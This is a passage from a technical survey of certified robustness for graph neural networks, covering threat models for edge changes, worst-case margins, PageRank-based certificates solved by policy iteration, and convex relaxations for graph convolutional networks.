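# Certified robustness of graph neural networks against changes to the graph

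## What a robustness guarantee for a graph neural network says

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model that takes a graph (a set of nodes joined by edges) and labels the nodes or the whole graph by passing information along the edges. Researchers have used GNNs to detect fraud, sort scientific papers by subject and classify breast cancers. In some of these uses, someone profits from a wrong label, and often that person controls part of the input. For example, a spammer can link his page to any other page, and someone with a fake account can follow real ones.

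A robustness certificate proves that no attacker who stays within a stated budget of changes to the graph can alter a particular prediction of a particular model. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, gave the first such proofs for changes to the edges. Most GNN defences come without a proof, and their designers test them against known attacks instead. These heuristic defences tend to perform poorly against attacks designed specifically for them. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, found this for seven popular defences.

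### The model and its input

Two matrices describe a graph with $n$ nodes. The adjacency matrix $A$ is $n \times n$, with $A_{ij} = 1$ if an edge joins nodes $i$ and $j$ and $0$ if not. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node. Most of this research uses citation graphs, where a node is a paper, an edge is a citation, and a row of $X$ records which words of a fixed vocabulary occur in the paper's abstract. Cora-ML, one of the usual test graphs, has 2,810 papers in 7 subject classes and 7,981 edges, so an edge joins about one in 500 pairs of nodes.

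In node classification, the model takes the whole graph and the labels of some nodes as input and predicts the labels of the rest. In graph classification, each input is a separate graph with a single label, for example a molecule labeled by whether it causes mutations in bacteria.

The standard GNN in this literature is the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. One layer computes

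$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2} H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \tilde A = A + I.$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds one vector per node, starting from $H^{(0)} = X$. Adding the identity matrix $I$ joins every node to itself, and $\tilde D$ is the diagonal matrix of the resulting degrees, so $\tilde d_v$ is the number of $v$'s neighbours plus one. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of trained weights, and $\sigma$ is usually the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers by zero. For each node $v$, the layer adds up the vectors of $v$ and its neighbours, giving each node $u$ in the sum the weight $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_v \tilde d_u}$, then applies $W^{(l)}$ and $\sigma$. The last layer omits the ReLU and gives one score per class, and the model predicts the class with the highest score. Kipf and Welling used two layers, so a node's prediction depends on nodes up to two steps away,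 which make up its receptive field.

A small example shows what one edge can do. Take three papers, $t$, $a$ and $b$, and give each a single feature: the number of physics terms in the abstract minus the number of biology terms. The values are $+1$ for $t$, $+1$ for $a$ and $-3$ for $b$. One edge joins $t$ and $a$. The model is a single GCN layer with $W = 1$ and no $\sigma$, and it labels a paper "physics" if the output is positive and "biology" if it is negative. At the start $\tilde d_t = \tilde d_a = 2$, and the output for $t$ is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 = 1$. Now an attacker adds an edge between $t$ and $b$. The degree of $t$ rises to 3, that of $b$ to 2, and the output becomes

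$$\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt 6} - \tfrac{3}{\sqrt 6} \approx -0.48.$$

The label of $t$ is now "biology", though nobody touched a word of its abstract. With three nodes there are only three pairs to tamper with, so it is easy to list every graph that the attacker can reach with at most one change:

| Graph | Output for $t$ |
|---|---|
| unchanged | 1.00 |
| edge $t$–$a$ deleted | 1.00 |
| edge $a$–$b$ added | 0.91 |
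| edge $t$–$b$ added | −0.48 |

The edge between $a$ and $b$ raises the degree of $a$, which reduces $a$'s contribution to $t$ even though the edge does not touch $t$. In a two-layer version of the model, again without $\sigma$, the words of $b$ would also reach $t$ through $a$, and the output would fall to 0.26.

Real graphs behave much like this. *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks* (2021) trained a two-layer GCN and then tried every possible change of a single edge at each target node. For most of these nodes, at least one such change altered the predicted class. One of them, in the Cora graph, had degree 12, and all the nodes within two steps of it belonged to its own class. Adding an edge changed the prediction for more nodes than deleting one did.

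### What the attacker may change

A certificate refers to a threat model, the exact set of changed graphs that the attacker may produce. Timing is part of it. In an evasion attack the trained weights are fixed and the attacker changes the graph afterwards. In a poisoning attack the change comes before training, so the weights themselves respond to it. In the notation of Mujkanovic and colleagues, both attackers look for an allowed matrix $\tilde A$ that maximizes a loss on $f_\theta(\tilde A, X)$. The evader faces a $\theta$ learned from the clean graph, and the poisoner faces

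$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta\, \ell_{\text{train}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde A, X), y\big).$$

A proof against poisoning must cover the model trained on each allowed graph. Poisoning can also change the training labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a threat model with one budget for flipped training labels and another for changed edges.

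Budgets limit how much the attacker may do. Bojchevski and Günnemann divide the possible edges into fixed ones, which the attacker cannot touch, and "fragile" ones, which he can switch on or off. If $E$ is the original edge set and $\tilde E$ the changed one, the global budget $B$ requires

$$|\tilde E \setminus E| + |E \setminus \tilde E| \le B,$$

that is, additions plus deletions come to at most $B$ in the whole graph. A local budget $b_v$ puts the same kind of limit on the edges at each single node $v$. (A "local attack" is something else: an attack aimed at one node's prediction, wherever in the graph the changes fall.) The scheme has lasted. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) keeps the fragile edges and both budgets and adds changes to the node features.

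Other threat models count additions and deletions separately. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) allows at most $r_a$ additions and $r_d$ deletions. *Collective Robustness Certificates* (2023) sets global limits on features added, features deleted, edges added and edges deleted. It also sets the same four kinds of limit for each node and caps the number of nodes the attacker controls.

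Separating additions from deletions makes sense because an average paper in Cora-ML has about six edges that could be deleted and some 2,800 that could be added, and a few new edges to papers of another class can easily outweigh the existing ones. Bojchevski and colleagues found edge additions the hardest case to certify. In *Verifying message-passing neural networks via topology-based bounds tightening*, Hojny, Zhang and colleagues (2024) consider only deletions when they certify nodes in large citation graphs, because additions make the set of graphs too large to search. With deletions alone, nothing outside a node's original receptive field can affect its prediction.

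A radius of five edges means little unless we know which edges it covers. The unit also varies. Bojchevski and Günnemann count directed edges, while the later smoothing certificates are measured in undirected edges, each of which counts as two directed edges.

A deletion certificate can show that edges an attacker has already added did not change the model's prediction. Suppose an attacker adds three edges before the model receives the graph. Deleting those edges would restore the clean graph, so if a certificate for the received graph covers three deletions, the model would have predicted the same label on the clean graph, which nobody has seen. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that in many applications an attacker can add edges more easily than remove them, and that certifying deletions is then the goal. This reasoning holds only if the added edges did not influence the model's weights.

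### The certificate as a minimum

Write $f_{t,c}(G)$ for the score that the model gives class $c$ at node $t$ of graph $G$, let $y$ be the class it predicts on the clean graph, and let $\mathcal Q$ be the set of graphs that the threat model allows. The worst-case margin is

$$m^*(t) = \min_{c \ne y}\ \min_{\tilde G \in \mathcal Q}\ \big[f_{t,y}(\tilde G) - f_{t,c}(\tilde G)\big].$$

If $m^*(t) > 0$, class $y$ scores higher than every other class on every allowed graph, so the prediction cannot change. The same holds for graph classification, without the $t$. The certified radius is the largest number of changes for which the prediction can be proved to stay the same.

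In the three-paper example, the output is the margin. If the attacker may make any one change, the minimum is −0.48 and no certificate exists. If the attacker may only make deletions, the minimum is 1.00. If the attacker may make one change but the local budget at $t$ is zero, the minimum is 0.91. The model and the node are the same in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from $\mathcal Q$.

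Listing every graph worked in that example because there were only four. A graph with ten nodes has 45 pairs, and up to five changes give 1,385,980 different graphs, which a computer can still check. Without a budget, there are $2^{45}$ graphs, about 35 trillion. Cora-ML has 3,946,645 pairs. At a million graphs per second, checking every single change takes four seconds, every combination of two takes three months, and every combination of three, about $10^{19}$ graphs, takes over 300,000 years. All certification methods for structure perturbations therefore avoid checking every graph, either by finding the minimum another way or by computing a provable lower bound on it.

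### Proofs from below, attacks from above

That last option is important for interpreting the results. A verification method is sound if everything it certifies is robust, and complete if it certifies everything that is robust. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey of formal verification, soundness rules out missed violations and completeness rules out false alarms. A certificate requires a sound method but not a complete one, and completeness is computationally demanding. Li, Xie and Li (2020) note in *SoK* that complete verification is NP-complete for ordinary ReLU networks, which in practice has limited it to small models.

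Incomplete methods usually solve a relaxation, an easier problem whose answer is a lower bound on $m^*$. Suppose the true worst-case margin of a node is 0.3. A relaxation that gives 0.1 certifies the node, but one that gives −0.2 does not, even though the node is robust. If the true margin were −0.1, every valid lower bound would be −0.1 or less, so neither relaxation could certify the node by mistake. When a node is not certified, either it is vulnerable or the bound was too loose, and only a complete method can distinguish these cases. When Bojchevski and Günnemann compute the exact minimum and it is negative, the graph that attains it is an adversarial example, which proves that the node is not robust.

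Attacks give an upper bound on a node's true radius, while certificates give a lower bound. If an attack flips a node's label with four edge changes, the radius is at most three. If a certificate holds for one change, the radius is at least one. Whether two or three changes could flip the label remains unknown until someone finds a better attack or a tighter proof. For a whole model, accuracy under an attack is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and the share of nodes that are provably both correct and stable is a lower bound. A weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is, and a loose certificate makes it look less robust, so a low certified figure is not in itself evidence of fragility.

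### Certified ratio, certified accuracy and the edge-blind baseline

Papers report certificates with two easily confused measures, certified ratio and certified accuracy. The certified ratio is the share of nodes whose predictions are provably stable, whether or not they are correct. Certified accuracy is the share whose predictions are both provably stable and correct. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 test nodes correctly, and certificates hold for 60 nodes, 52 of which it labels correctly. The certified ratio is 60% and the certified accuracy is 52%. A model that puts every node in the same class has a certified ratio of 100% at any budget, even though it is useless as a classifier. The certified ratio is a fair measure of stability, but it should be reported with an accuracy figure.

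Certified accuracy against edge changes also needs a baseline, and the obvious one is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain neural network that classifies each node from its own row of $X$ and ignores the edges. No edge change can affect an MLP, before training or after, so its certified accuracy against structure perturbations equals its ordinary accuracy at every budget, with no proof technique needed. A graph neural network with lower certified accuracy than this gives a weaker guarantee than ignoring the graph would. Gosch and colleagues conclude that such certified accuracy is trivial, and they cut that part of the curve out of their plots.

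This is a demanding standard, as shown by the accuracies that Gosch and colleagues measured without an attacker. GAT, a graph attention network, learns how much weight to give each neighbour. APPNP first classifies each node from its features, then spreads the results over the graph.

| Graph | MLP | GCN | GAT | APPNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 77.0% | 85.1% |
| CiteSeer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 65.0% | 72.3% |
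| Cora | 67.8% | 76.2% | 75.8% | 83.4% |
| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 79.0% | 87.5% |

Certified accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy, so a GNN's certified accuracy under changes to the graph can exceed an MLP's accuracy by at most the gap between their clean accuracies. For the GCN on Cora-ML, that gap is under five percentage points. On CiteSeer, the GCN is less accurate than the MLP even without an attack, so no structure certificate, however tight, could make it the better choice. These gaps are specific to this set-up, which uses very small networks and labels 30% of the nodes for training. A fair comparison trains the MLP on the same split as the GNN. Mujkanovic and colleagues apply the same idea to attacks. They measure a defence's robustness only up to the budget at which its accuracy falls to that of an MLP, because beyond that point discarding the graph is the better defence.

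The MLP is immune to edge changes but not to flipped training labels. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), it had the lowest certified ratio of all the models at small budgets. *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) also found that nearly all GNNs had higher certified accuracy than the MLP at small to intermediate budgets on one version of Cora-ML. The graph helps against these kinds of attacks, presumably because clean neighbours dilute the effect of a corrupted one.

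### What a certificate rules out, and what it leaves exposed

An adaptive attack, designed with full knowledge of the defence, can defeat a heuristic defence because tests with older attacks covered only some of the allowed graphs. The minimum in the definition of $m^*$ is over all of them, so it makes no difference how an attacker finds his graph or whether he knows the weights, the training data or the certificate itself. Any graph he finds is either in $\mathcal Q$, where the proof covers it, or outside the threat model. Bojchevski and colleagues call certificates "by definition unbreakable", which is fair within $\mathcal Q$ if the proof is correct and the method deterministic.

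The guarantee does not extend outside $\mathcal Q$. A certificate for three changed edges does not cover a fourth, and a certificate for edge changes does not cover edited abstracts or new nodes. A certificate against evasion does not cover an attacker who changed the graph before training. The budget is a modelling assumption about how much an attacker can change, and a real attacker may exceed it.

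A stable prediction can still be wrong. The certified class may have been incorrect to begin with, which is why certified accuracy is the stricter measure. The correct class may also change along with the graph. If a paper with a single citation gains three citations to biology papers, perhaps it should now count as biology, and a model certified to keep predicting "physics" does not take the new evidence into account. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) examined this with synthetic graphs from a known random process, where one can work out whether an edit has changed a node's true class. A large fraction of the graphs in commonly used perturbation sets had such a change, and every GNN tested often kept its old prediction on them. The paper calls this "over-robustness". If links help determine a node's class, a large certified radius at a node with few edges is dubious.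 Stability is desirable if the attacker merely forges links and the node's true class stays the same. An MLP is the extreme case, perfectly stable because it doesn't use the links.

Some certificates are probabilistic rather than strict proofs. Methods based on random sampling estimate how often a model predicts each class over many randomly altered copies of the graph, and this estimate can be wrong. The user chooses in advance the probability that the guarantee holds, such as 99%, which leaves a small chance that the method certifies a node whose prediction an attacker could change.

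## Certificates for models built on PageRank

The first certificate for edge changes uses no random sampling, and for local budgets it finds the worst-case margin exactly. Bojchevski and Günnemann achieved this by restricting the model to use the graph only once, at the end, to average scores it has already computed for each node separately, whereas a GCN mixes the graph with trained weights at every layer. The averaging weights come from PageRank, Google's measure of the importance of web pages, and mathematicians had already worked out how far changing links can raise or lower a PageRank.

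### A margin that is linear in PageRank

Imagine a random walker who starts at node $t$. At each step he follows a random outgoing edge with probability $\alpha$, and otherwise he jumps back to $t$. The personalized PageRank $\pi_t(u)$ is the share of his time that he spends at node $u$ in the long run. If $D$ is the diagonal matrix of out-degrees, these shares form row $t$ of the matrix

$$\Pi = (1-\alpha)\left(I - \alpha D^{-1}A\right)^{-1} = (1-\alpha)\sum_{k \ge 0} \alpha^k \left(D^{-1}A\right)^k .$$

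The damping factor $\alpha$ is usually 0.85, so the walker takes between five and six steps on average before he jumps back.

Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann, in *Predict then Propagate* (2018), turned this into a GNN called PPNP. A small neural network first reads the features of each node $u$ and gives it a score $H_{u,c}$ for every class $c$. The model then averages these scores over the graph. PPNP normalizes the edges symmetrically, as a GCN does. Bojchevski and Günnemann replaced that matrix with $\Pi$, called the result π-PPNP, and found that it predicts about as well. Its margin between the predicted class $y$ and another class $c$ is

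$$m_{y,c}(t) = \sum_u \pi_t(u)\,\big(H_{u,y} - H_{u,c}\big).$$

An attacker who changes edges can redirect the walker but cannot affect $H$, which depends only on the features. If each node $u$ has a reward $r_u = H_{u,c} - H_{u,y}$, the attacker's task is to choose edges that maximize the walker's average reward. The prediction changes if the attacker can make this average positive.

Website owners face the same problem when they choose links to raise a page's rank. With $d$ optional links there are $2^d$ possible graphs, but Csáji, Jungers and Blondel (2009) showed in *PageRank Optimization by Edge Selection* that an algorithm can find the best one in polynomial time. They treated the choice as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between states, picks an action in each and collects rewards. Fercoq, Akian and colleagues (2010) extended the result to general rewards in *Ergodic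 Control and Polyhedral approaches to PageRank Optimization*. In their version the nodes are the states, and an action chooses which of a node's optional links to include. A policy fixes one action per node, so it specifies the whole graph.

The certificate also applies without modification to two older methods, label propagation and feature propagation, because their scores are also a PageRank average of some matrix $H$. Label propagation spreads the known labels over the graph, and feature propagation spreads the features and then applies a linear classifier.

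### Finding the worst graph with local budgets

The set of fragile edges determines which attacks the certificate covers. The attacker can only delete edges if the set contains only existing edges, but can also add edges if it contains every pair of nodes. Edges are directed, so the local budget $b_v$ applies to the edges that leave $v$.

Bojchevski and Günnemann search for the worst graph by policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. They start from an arbitrary set of flipped edges and repeat four steps:

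1. Solve the linear system $(I - \alpha D^{-1}A)\,x = r$ for the current graph. The solution $x_v$ is the total reward that a walker starting at $v$ expects to collect before his first jump, and the margin at $v$ is $-(1-\alpha)x_v$.
2. Score every possible flip. The mean of $x$ over the current out-neighbours of $v$ is $\bar x_v = (x_v - r_v)/\alpha$. Adding an edge from $v$ to $j$ scores $x_j - \bar x_v$, because it helps the attacker if $j$ is better than the current mean. Deleting an original edge scores $\bar x_v - x_j$.
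3. At each node $v$, keep the flips with positive scores, up to the $b_v$ largest.
4. Apply these flips to the original graph and go back to step 1. Stop when the set of flips no longer changes.

The greedy choice in step 3 works even though each added or deleted edge changes the degree and therefore the weight of all the others. This is because a set of neighbours has a mean above $\bar x_v$ exactly when its members' differences from $\bar x_v$ have a positive sum. Keeping the largest positive scores makes that sum as large as the budget permits, so if any allowed change at $v$ would help, step 3 finds one that does. Since there are finitely many policies and each round strictly improves on the last, the procedure must stop, and it stops at an optimum, as *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains for policy iteration in general.

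Policy iteration takes few rounds in practice, but it is less clear how many it can take in theory. Bojchevski and Günnemann state that the number does not depend on the size of the graph. However, *Policy Iteration is well suited to optimize PageRank* (Hollanders, Delvenne and Jungers, 2011) proves a bound for the version without budgets that grows with the number of nodes, though only polynomially when the jump probability is fixed. In over three million tests on small random graphs with four optional edges, Hollanders et al. never saw more than four rounds. Bojchevski and Günnemann needed only a few rounds, and a few seconds, with 10,000 fragile edges.

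### Four papers by hand

This example has four papers, $t$, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and two classes, physics and biology. The neural network's physics score minus its biology score is $+2$ for $t$ and $a$, $-10$ for $b$ and $-9$ for $c$. The fixed edges are $t \to a$, $a \to t$, $b \to a$ and $c \to a$. The attacker may add $t \to b$, $t \to c$ and $c \to b$, with a local budget of one at each node. To keep the numbers small, let $\alpha = \tfrac12$.

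The model labels $t$ as physics, and the attacker wants biology, so the rewards are $-2$, $-2$, $10$ and $9$. In the original graph, the first equation is $x_t = -2 + \tfrac12 x_a$, and the others have the same form.

| Round | Added edges | $x_t$ | $x_a$ | $x_b$ | $x_c$ | Margin of $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | −4.00 | −4.00 | 8.00 | 7.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | $t \to b$, $c \to b$ | −0.31 | −2.15 | 8.92 | 10.69 | 0.15 |
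| 2 | $t \to c$, $c \to b$ | 0.23 | −1.89 | 9.06 | 10.79 | −0.11 |

At the start, the only neighbour of $t$ is $a$, so the mean at $t$ is $-4$. An edge from $t$ to $b$ scores $8 - (-4) = 12$ and an edge to $c$ scores 11. The budget allows only one, so the algorithm picks the edge to $b$. At $c$, it picks the edge to $b$, which also scores 12. This new edge makes $c$ a better destination for $t$ than $b$. The mean at $t$ is now 3.38, and an edge to $c$ scores 7.31 while an edge to $b$ scores 5.54, so the algorithm replaces the edge from $t$ to $b$ with one from $t$ to $c$. The next round picks the same two edges, and the algorithm stops.

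Only six graphs are allowed here, so we can check the answer. The margin of $t$ is 2.00 if nothing changes or if only $c \to b$ appears, 0.15 whenever $t$ links to $b$, and 0.31 if $t$ links to $c$ alone. It is negative only when $t \to c$ and $c \to b$ both appear.

After round 1 the margin was still positive, so stopping there would have certified a vulnerable node. Each intermediate margin belongs to one particular graph, like the result of an attack, and only the last one is a minimum. A negative margin in any round proves that the node is not robust. With local budgets alone, every node can therefore be proved either robust or not robust, except in exact ties.

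The run also certifies $a$, whose margin is 0.94 on the final graph and no smaller on any other allowed graph. A better choice of edges at one node raises the expected reward of every walker who passes through it and lowers no other walker's, so the same graph is the worst one for all starting nodes. Because the search depends only on the pair of classes and not on the target node, $K(K-1)$ runs give the certificates for all nodes when there are $K$ classes. Cora-ML needs 42 runs.

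### Why a global budget is harder

A local budget of one still lets the attacker change an edge at every node at once, which on Cora-ML could mean 2,810 changes. A global budget limits the total number of changes, but the algorithm then no longer works, because it chooses the flips at each node independently, and a change at one node now leaves less budget for the others.

The attacker's problem is itself hard, because it includes the link building problem as a special case. In link building, someone may add $k$ new links pointing to a page and wants to maximize its PageRank. The attacker's problem becomes this one when that page has a reward of 1 and all others have 0, only the links into it are fragile, and the global budget is $k$. Earlier work proved that link building is NP-hard and W[1]-hard. W[1]-hardness means that an algorithm whose running time is a function of $k$ times a polynomial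 in the size of the graph would yield an algorithm of the same kind for every problem in the class W[1], including finding $k$ nodes with no edges among them in a regular graph. Bojchevski and Günnemann conclude that, under the usual complexity assumptions, the attacker's problem does not even have an efficient scheme for approximating the optimum to any desired accuracy.

They settle for a lower bound on the margin, which they compute in three stages. A node with 20 fragile edges has about a million possible subsets of those edges, so the first stage replaces the choice among subsets with a separate yes-or-no choice for each edge. They add an auxiliary node $v_{ij}$ for each fragile edge from $i$ to $j$. A walker at $i$ picks uniformly among the fixed and fragile edges, and if it picks a fragile one, it moves to $v_{ij}$. If the edge is "on", the walker continues to $j$ with probability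 $\alpha$. If the edge is "off", the walker returns to $i$ with probability 1, and a reward of $-r_i$ cancels the extra reward it collects there. The walker then draws again until it picks an edge that exists, so its behaviour matches a walk on the graph without the missing edges.

This process has an equivalent linear program, an optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, which standard software solves quickly. One variable $x_i$ measures the traffic through node $i$. Two more, $x^0_{ij}$ and $x^1_{ij}$, measure the traffic that meets the fragile edge in its off and on state, and they satisfy

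$$x^0_{ij} + x^1_{ij} = \frac{x_i}{d_i},$$

where $d_i$ counts the fixed and fragile edges at $i$. In an optimal policy only one of the two is nonzero. Every flipped edge at $i$ carries the same traffic $x_i/d_i$, so a linear constraint can count the flips at one node, and the local budget fits into the program.

Across nodes the traffic differs, and the sum of the flows no longer counts edges. The second stage therefore adds counters $\beta^0_{ij}$ and $\beta^1_{ij}$ between 0 and 1, with $\beta^0_{ij} + \beta^1_{ij} = 1$, and ties them to the traffic through the products

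$$x^0_{ij}\beta^1_{ij} = 0, \qquad x^1_{ij}\beta^0_{ij} = 0.$$

If an edge is off, $\beta^0_{ij}$ must be 1, and if it is on, $\beta^1_{ij}$ must be 1. The global budget caps the sum of the counters that correspond to changes. This program is exact, but the products of variables make it non-convex and hard to solve.

The third stage relaxes it. Suppose we know an upper bound $\bar x_i$ on the traffic through each node. The reformulation-linearization technique, which replaces products with linear inequalities built from such bounds, reduces all the quadratic constraints and the counters to a single linear constraint:

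$$\sum_{\text{changed edges } (i,j)} \frac{x_i}{\bar x_i} \le B.$$

A changed edge at node $i$ now counts as $x_i/\bar x_i$ toward the budget instead of 1. This is never more than 1, so every real attack within the budget remains possible in the relaxed problem, and the resulting bound is valid. But the relaxed problem also allows attacks that exceed the real budget. For example, if the traffic through $i$ is half its upper bound, a budget of ten allows twenty changes there. The upper bounds on traffic therefore need to be tight. Bojchevski and Günnemann compute them with policy iteration, using a reward of 1 at the node in question and 0 everywhere else.

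The relaxation lacks both advantages of the local method. A negative bound does not prove that a node is vulnerable, although one can apply the suggested changes and see whether the prediction flips. The worst graph also depends on the target node, so each node needs a separate linear program for every competing class. In their experiments with global budgets, Bojchevski and Günnemann certified a random sample of 150 test nodes.

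### What the certificate found on citation graphs

The experiments on Cora-ML and Citeseer used 20 labelled papers per class for training and a local budget that depends on degree:

$$b_v = \max(d_v - 11 + s,\ 0).$$

Here $s$ is the strength of the attack. At $s = 5$, the attacker can make six changes to a paper with twelve edges and none to a paper with six or fewer. Bojchevski and Günnemann justify the rule by noting that nodes of high degree tend to be more robust. At low strengths, the rule also prevents the attacker from changing the outgoing edges of most papers in these sparse graphs, though he can still affect their predictions by changing edges further along the walk.

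Far more nodes were certifiably robust when the attacker could only delete edges than when he could also add them. *Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness on Graphs* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2020) later reported that, with both kinds of change allowed, $s = 5$ and no global limit, 48% of nodes on Citeseer were robust but only 13% on Cora-ML. Because the method is exact, each of the other 87% of Cora-ML's nodes has an allowed graph that changes its label. This result reflects the attacker's power as much as the model's weakness, since he may rewire every well-connected paper in the graph.

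*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) distinguished additions from deletions by giving them different costs in the same algorithm. Raising the cost of an addition from 1 to 4 almost tripled certified accuracy in some cases, whereas raising the cost of a deletion by the same factor added at most 2.9 percentage points on Citeseer.

Adding a global budget to the local one raised the number of certified nodes, even with the loose bound. Bojchevski and Günnemann tested this only with deletions.

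Lowering the damping factor $\alpha$ also made π-PPNP considerably more robust and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%. Robustness improves because, by the formula for $\Pi$, a node's own score always has a weight of at least $1-\alpha$ in its prediction, whatever the attacker does to the edges. At $\alpha = 0$ the walker never leaves $t$, and the model becomes the baseline that ignores edges. Bojchevski and Günnemann recommend setting $\alpha$ as low as accuracy allows.

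Under the same budget, nodes tended to have a higher worst-case margin when more of the nodes within two steps belonged to the same class, a share that Bojchevski and Günnemann call neighbourhood purity. This makes sense, since a random walk that starts among papers of one class has to go further to reach papers of another. π-PPNP was the most robust of the three kinds of model. Label propagation was less robust, presumably because it doesn't use node features.

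### Training for a larger worst-case margin

If the worst-case margin can be computed, a model can also be trained to increase it. This usually requires differentiating through an inner optimization problem, but here Danskin's theorem allows the worst-case graph to be held fixed. The derivative of the margin with respect to $H_{u,y}$ is then the PageRank $\pi^*_t(u)$ on that graph.

Bojchevski and Günnemann tried two training objectives. The robust cross-entropy applies the usual classification loss to the worst-case margins in place of the ordinary scores. The hinge penalty keeps the usual loss and adds

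$$\sum_{c \ne y} \max\big(0,\ M - m^*_{y,c}(v)\big)$$

for each labelled node $v$, which is zero once the node is robust with a margin of at least $M$. They trained against deletions with $s = 10$, and the share of certified nodes rose by about 13% at that strength. On Citeseer the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that balances precision and recall, rose as well, from 0.70 to 0.72 with the robust cross-entropy and 0.73 with the hinge penalty.

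Later experiments did not reproduce the gain in accuracy. Tao and colleagues used both objectives as baselines for their own method, and accuracy on the unattacked graph fell. On Citeseer it went from 74.5% to 73.6% with the robust cross-entropy and 71.9% with the hinge penalty, and on Cora-ML from 83.7% to 82.0% and 80.9%. The certified ratio against both kinds of change rose by about six and four points on Citeseer, but by less than one and by three on Cora-ML. A follow-up paper, *Graph Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness* (Tao, Cao and colleagues, 2023), measured accuracy on perturbed graphs taken from the certification procedure. On Cora-ML the ordinary model's accuracy was 74.4%, while the robustly trained models reached only 46.2% and 51.6%. On Citeseer the robustly trained models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary one. Robust training with these margins may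 help in a particular setting, but it does not reliably improve results.

Their own proposal restricts the attacker and leaves the model unchanged. It chooses pairs of nodes to "immunize", which turns fragile pairs into fixed ones. Protecting 1% of all pairs raised the certified ratio from 48% to 63% on Citeseer and from 13% to 26% on Cora-ML, with no loss of accuracy. But 1% of the pairs in Cora-ML is at least 39,000, about five times the number of citations, and the defender needs a way to enforce the protection.

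### Where the method stops

Policy iteration requires each node to choose its outgoing edges independently, which is impossible in an undirected graph because each edge must appear in both directions or neither. Constraints between edges can make PageRank optimization intractable. Csáji and colleagues proved that it becomes NP-hard when some pairs of edges exclude each other. A certificate against a directed attacker is still valid for an undirected graph, since the directed attacker can make every change that an undirected one can. But a verdict of "not robust" may be wrong, because the counterexample may contain one-way edges that no undirected attacker could create.

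Bojchevski and Günnemann also barred the attacker from deleting the edges of a minimum spanning tree, a smallest set of edges that connects all the nodes. This keeps every node reachable whatever the attacker does, which simplifies the theory, though they note that a weaker condition would suffice. In the experiments on Cora-ML, the tree protected 2,809 edges, roughly a third of the total, so the deletion results apply to an attacker who cannot cut any paper off from the rest.

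Graph size is a lesser obstacle. The local certificate took a few seconds on random graphs with more than 10,000 nodes and also ran on PubMed, which has 19,717 nodes. Tao and colleagues' method uses the full matrix $\Pi$, which has an entry for every pair of nodes, so they had to reduce their social network to about 3,000 nodes.

The most serious restriction is on which models the method can certify. A reviewer of Bojchevski and Günnemann pointed out that the argument requires a margin that is linear in PageRank, which is false for GCNs and graph attention networks, and another called the method "limited to a very specific type of GNN". A GCN applies the ReLU between two rounds of averaging, so an edge change alters the hidden vectors as well as the weights of the final average, and the walker's rewards are not fixed. Certifying a GCN requires either relaxing the network itself or using a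 method that treats it as a black box.

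## Convex relaxations for graph convolutional networks

A GCN is easier to relax when the attacker changes only node features (the papers' words) and not edges (the citations), because the averaging weights then stay constant. *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) certifies GCNs against this kind of attacker. A year later, Zügner and Günnemann extended the approach to edges, reusing much of the feature certificate.

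Let $\hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$ be the normalized adjacency matrix. A two-layer GCN computes

$$Z = \hat A X W^{(0)} + b^{(0)}, \qquad H = \max(Z, 0), \qquad \text{scores} = \hat A H W^{(1)} + b^{(1)},$$

where $b^{(0)}$ and $b^{(1)}$ are trained constants. The features are binary, and the attacker may flip at most $q$ of them at any one node and at most $Q$ in total. He may edit any paper in the target's receptive field, and the method drops all the others.

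### From the ReLU to a linear program

The method starts by bounding the input $Z_{uj}$ of each hidden unit $j$ at each relevant node $u$. Adding word $d$ to paper $n$ changes this input by $\hat A_{un}W^{(0)}_{dj}$, and removing the word subtracts the same amount. For the upper bound, the method finds the $q$ flips in each neighbouring paper that raise the input most, and adds the $Q$ largest of these increases to the clean input. For example, if the clean input is 0.5, $Q$ is 2, and the two largest increases are 1.5 and 1.0, the upper bound is 3. If the two largest decreases are 0.9 and 0.6, the lower bound is −1.

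An attacker can reach each of these bounds, so they are the tightest possible for a single unit, but each may require a different attack. A simple method would propagate the intervals through the rest of the network and compare the lowest possible score of the predicted class with the highest possible score of every other class. This in effect lets the attacker make different changes for different units. Zügner and Günnemann instead keep track of the shared features, and *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* notes that their guarantee is always at least as strong as the interval method's.

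To do this they replace the ReLU with linear constraints. Let $z$ be a unit's input, $h$ its output, and $l$ and $u$ the bounds on $z$. If $l < 0 < u$, the constraints are

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

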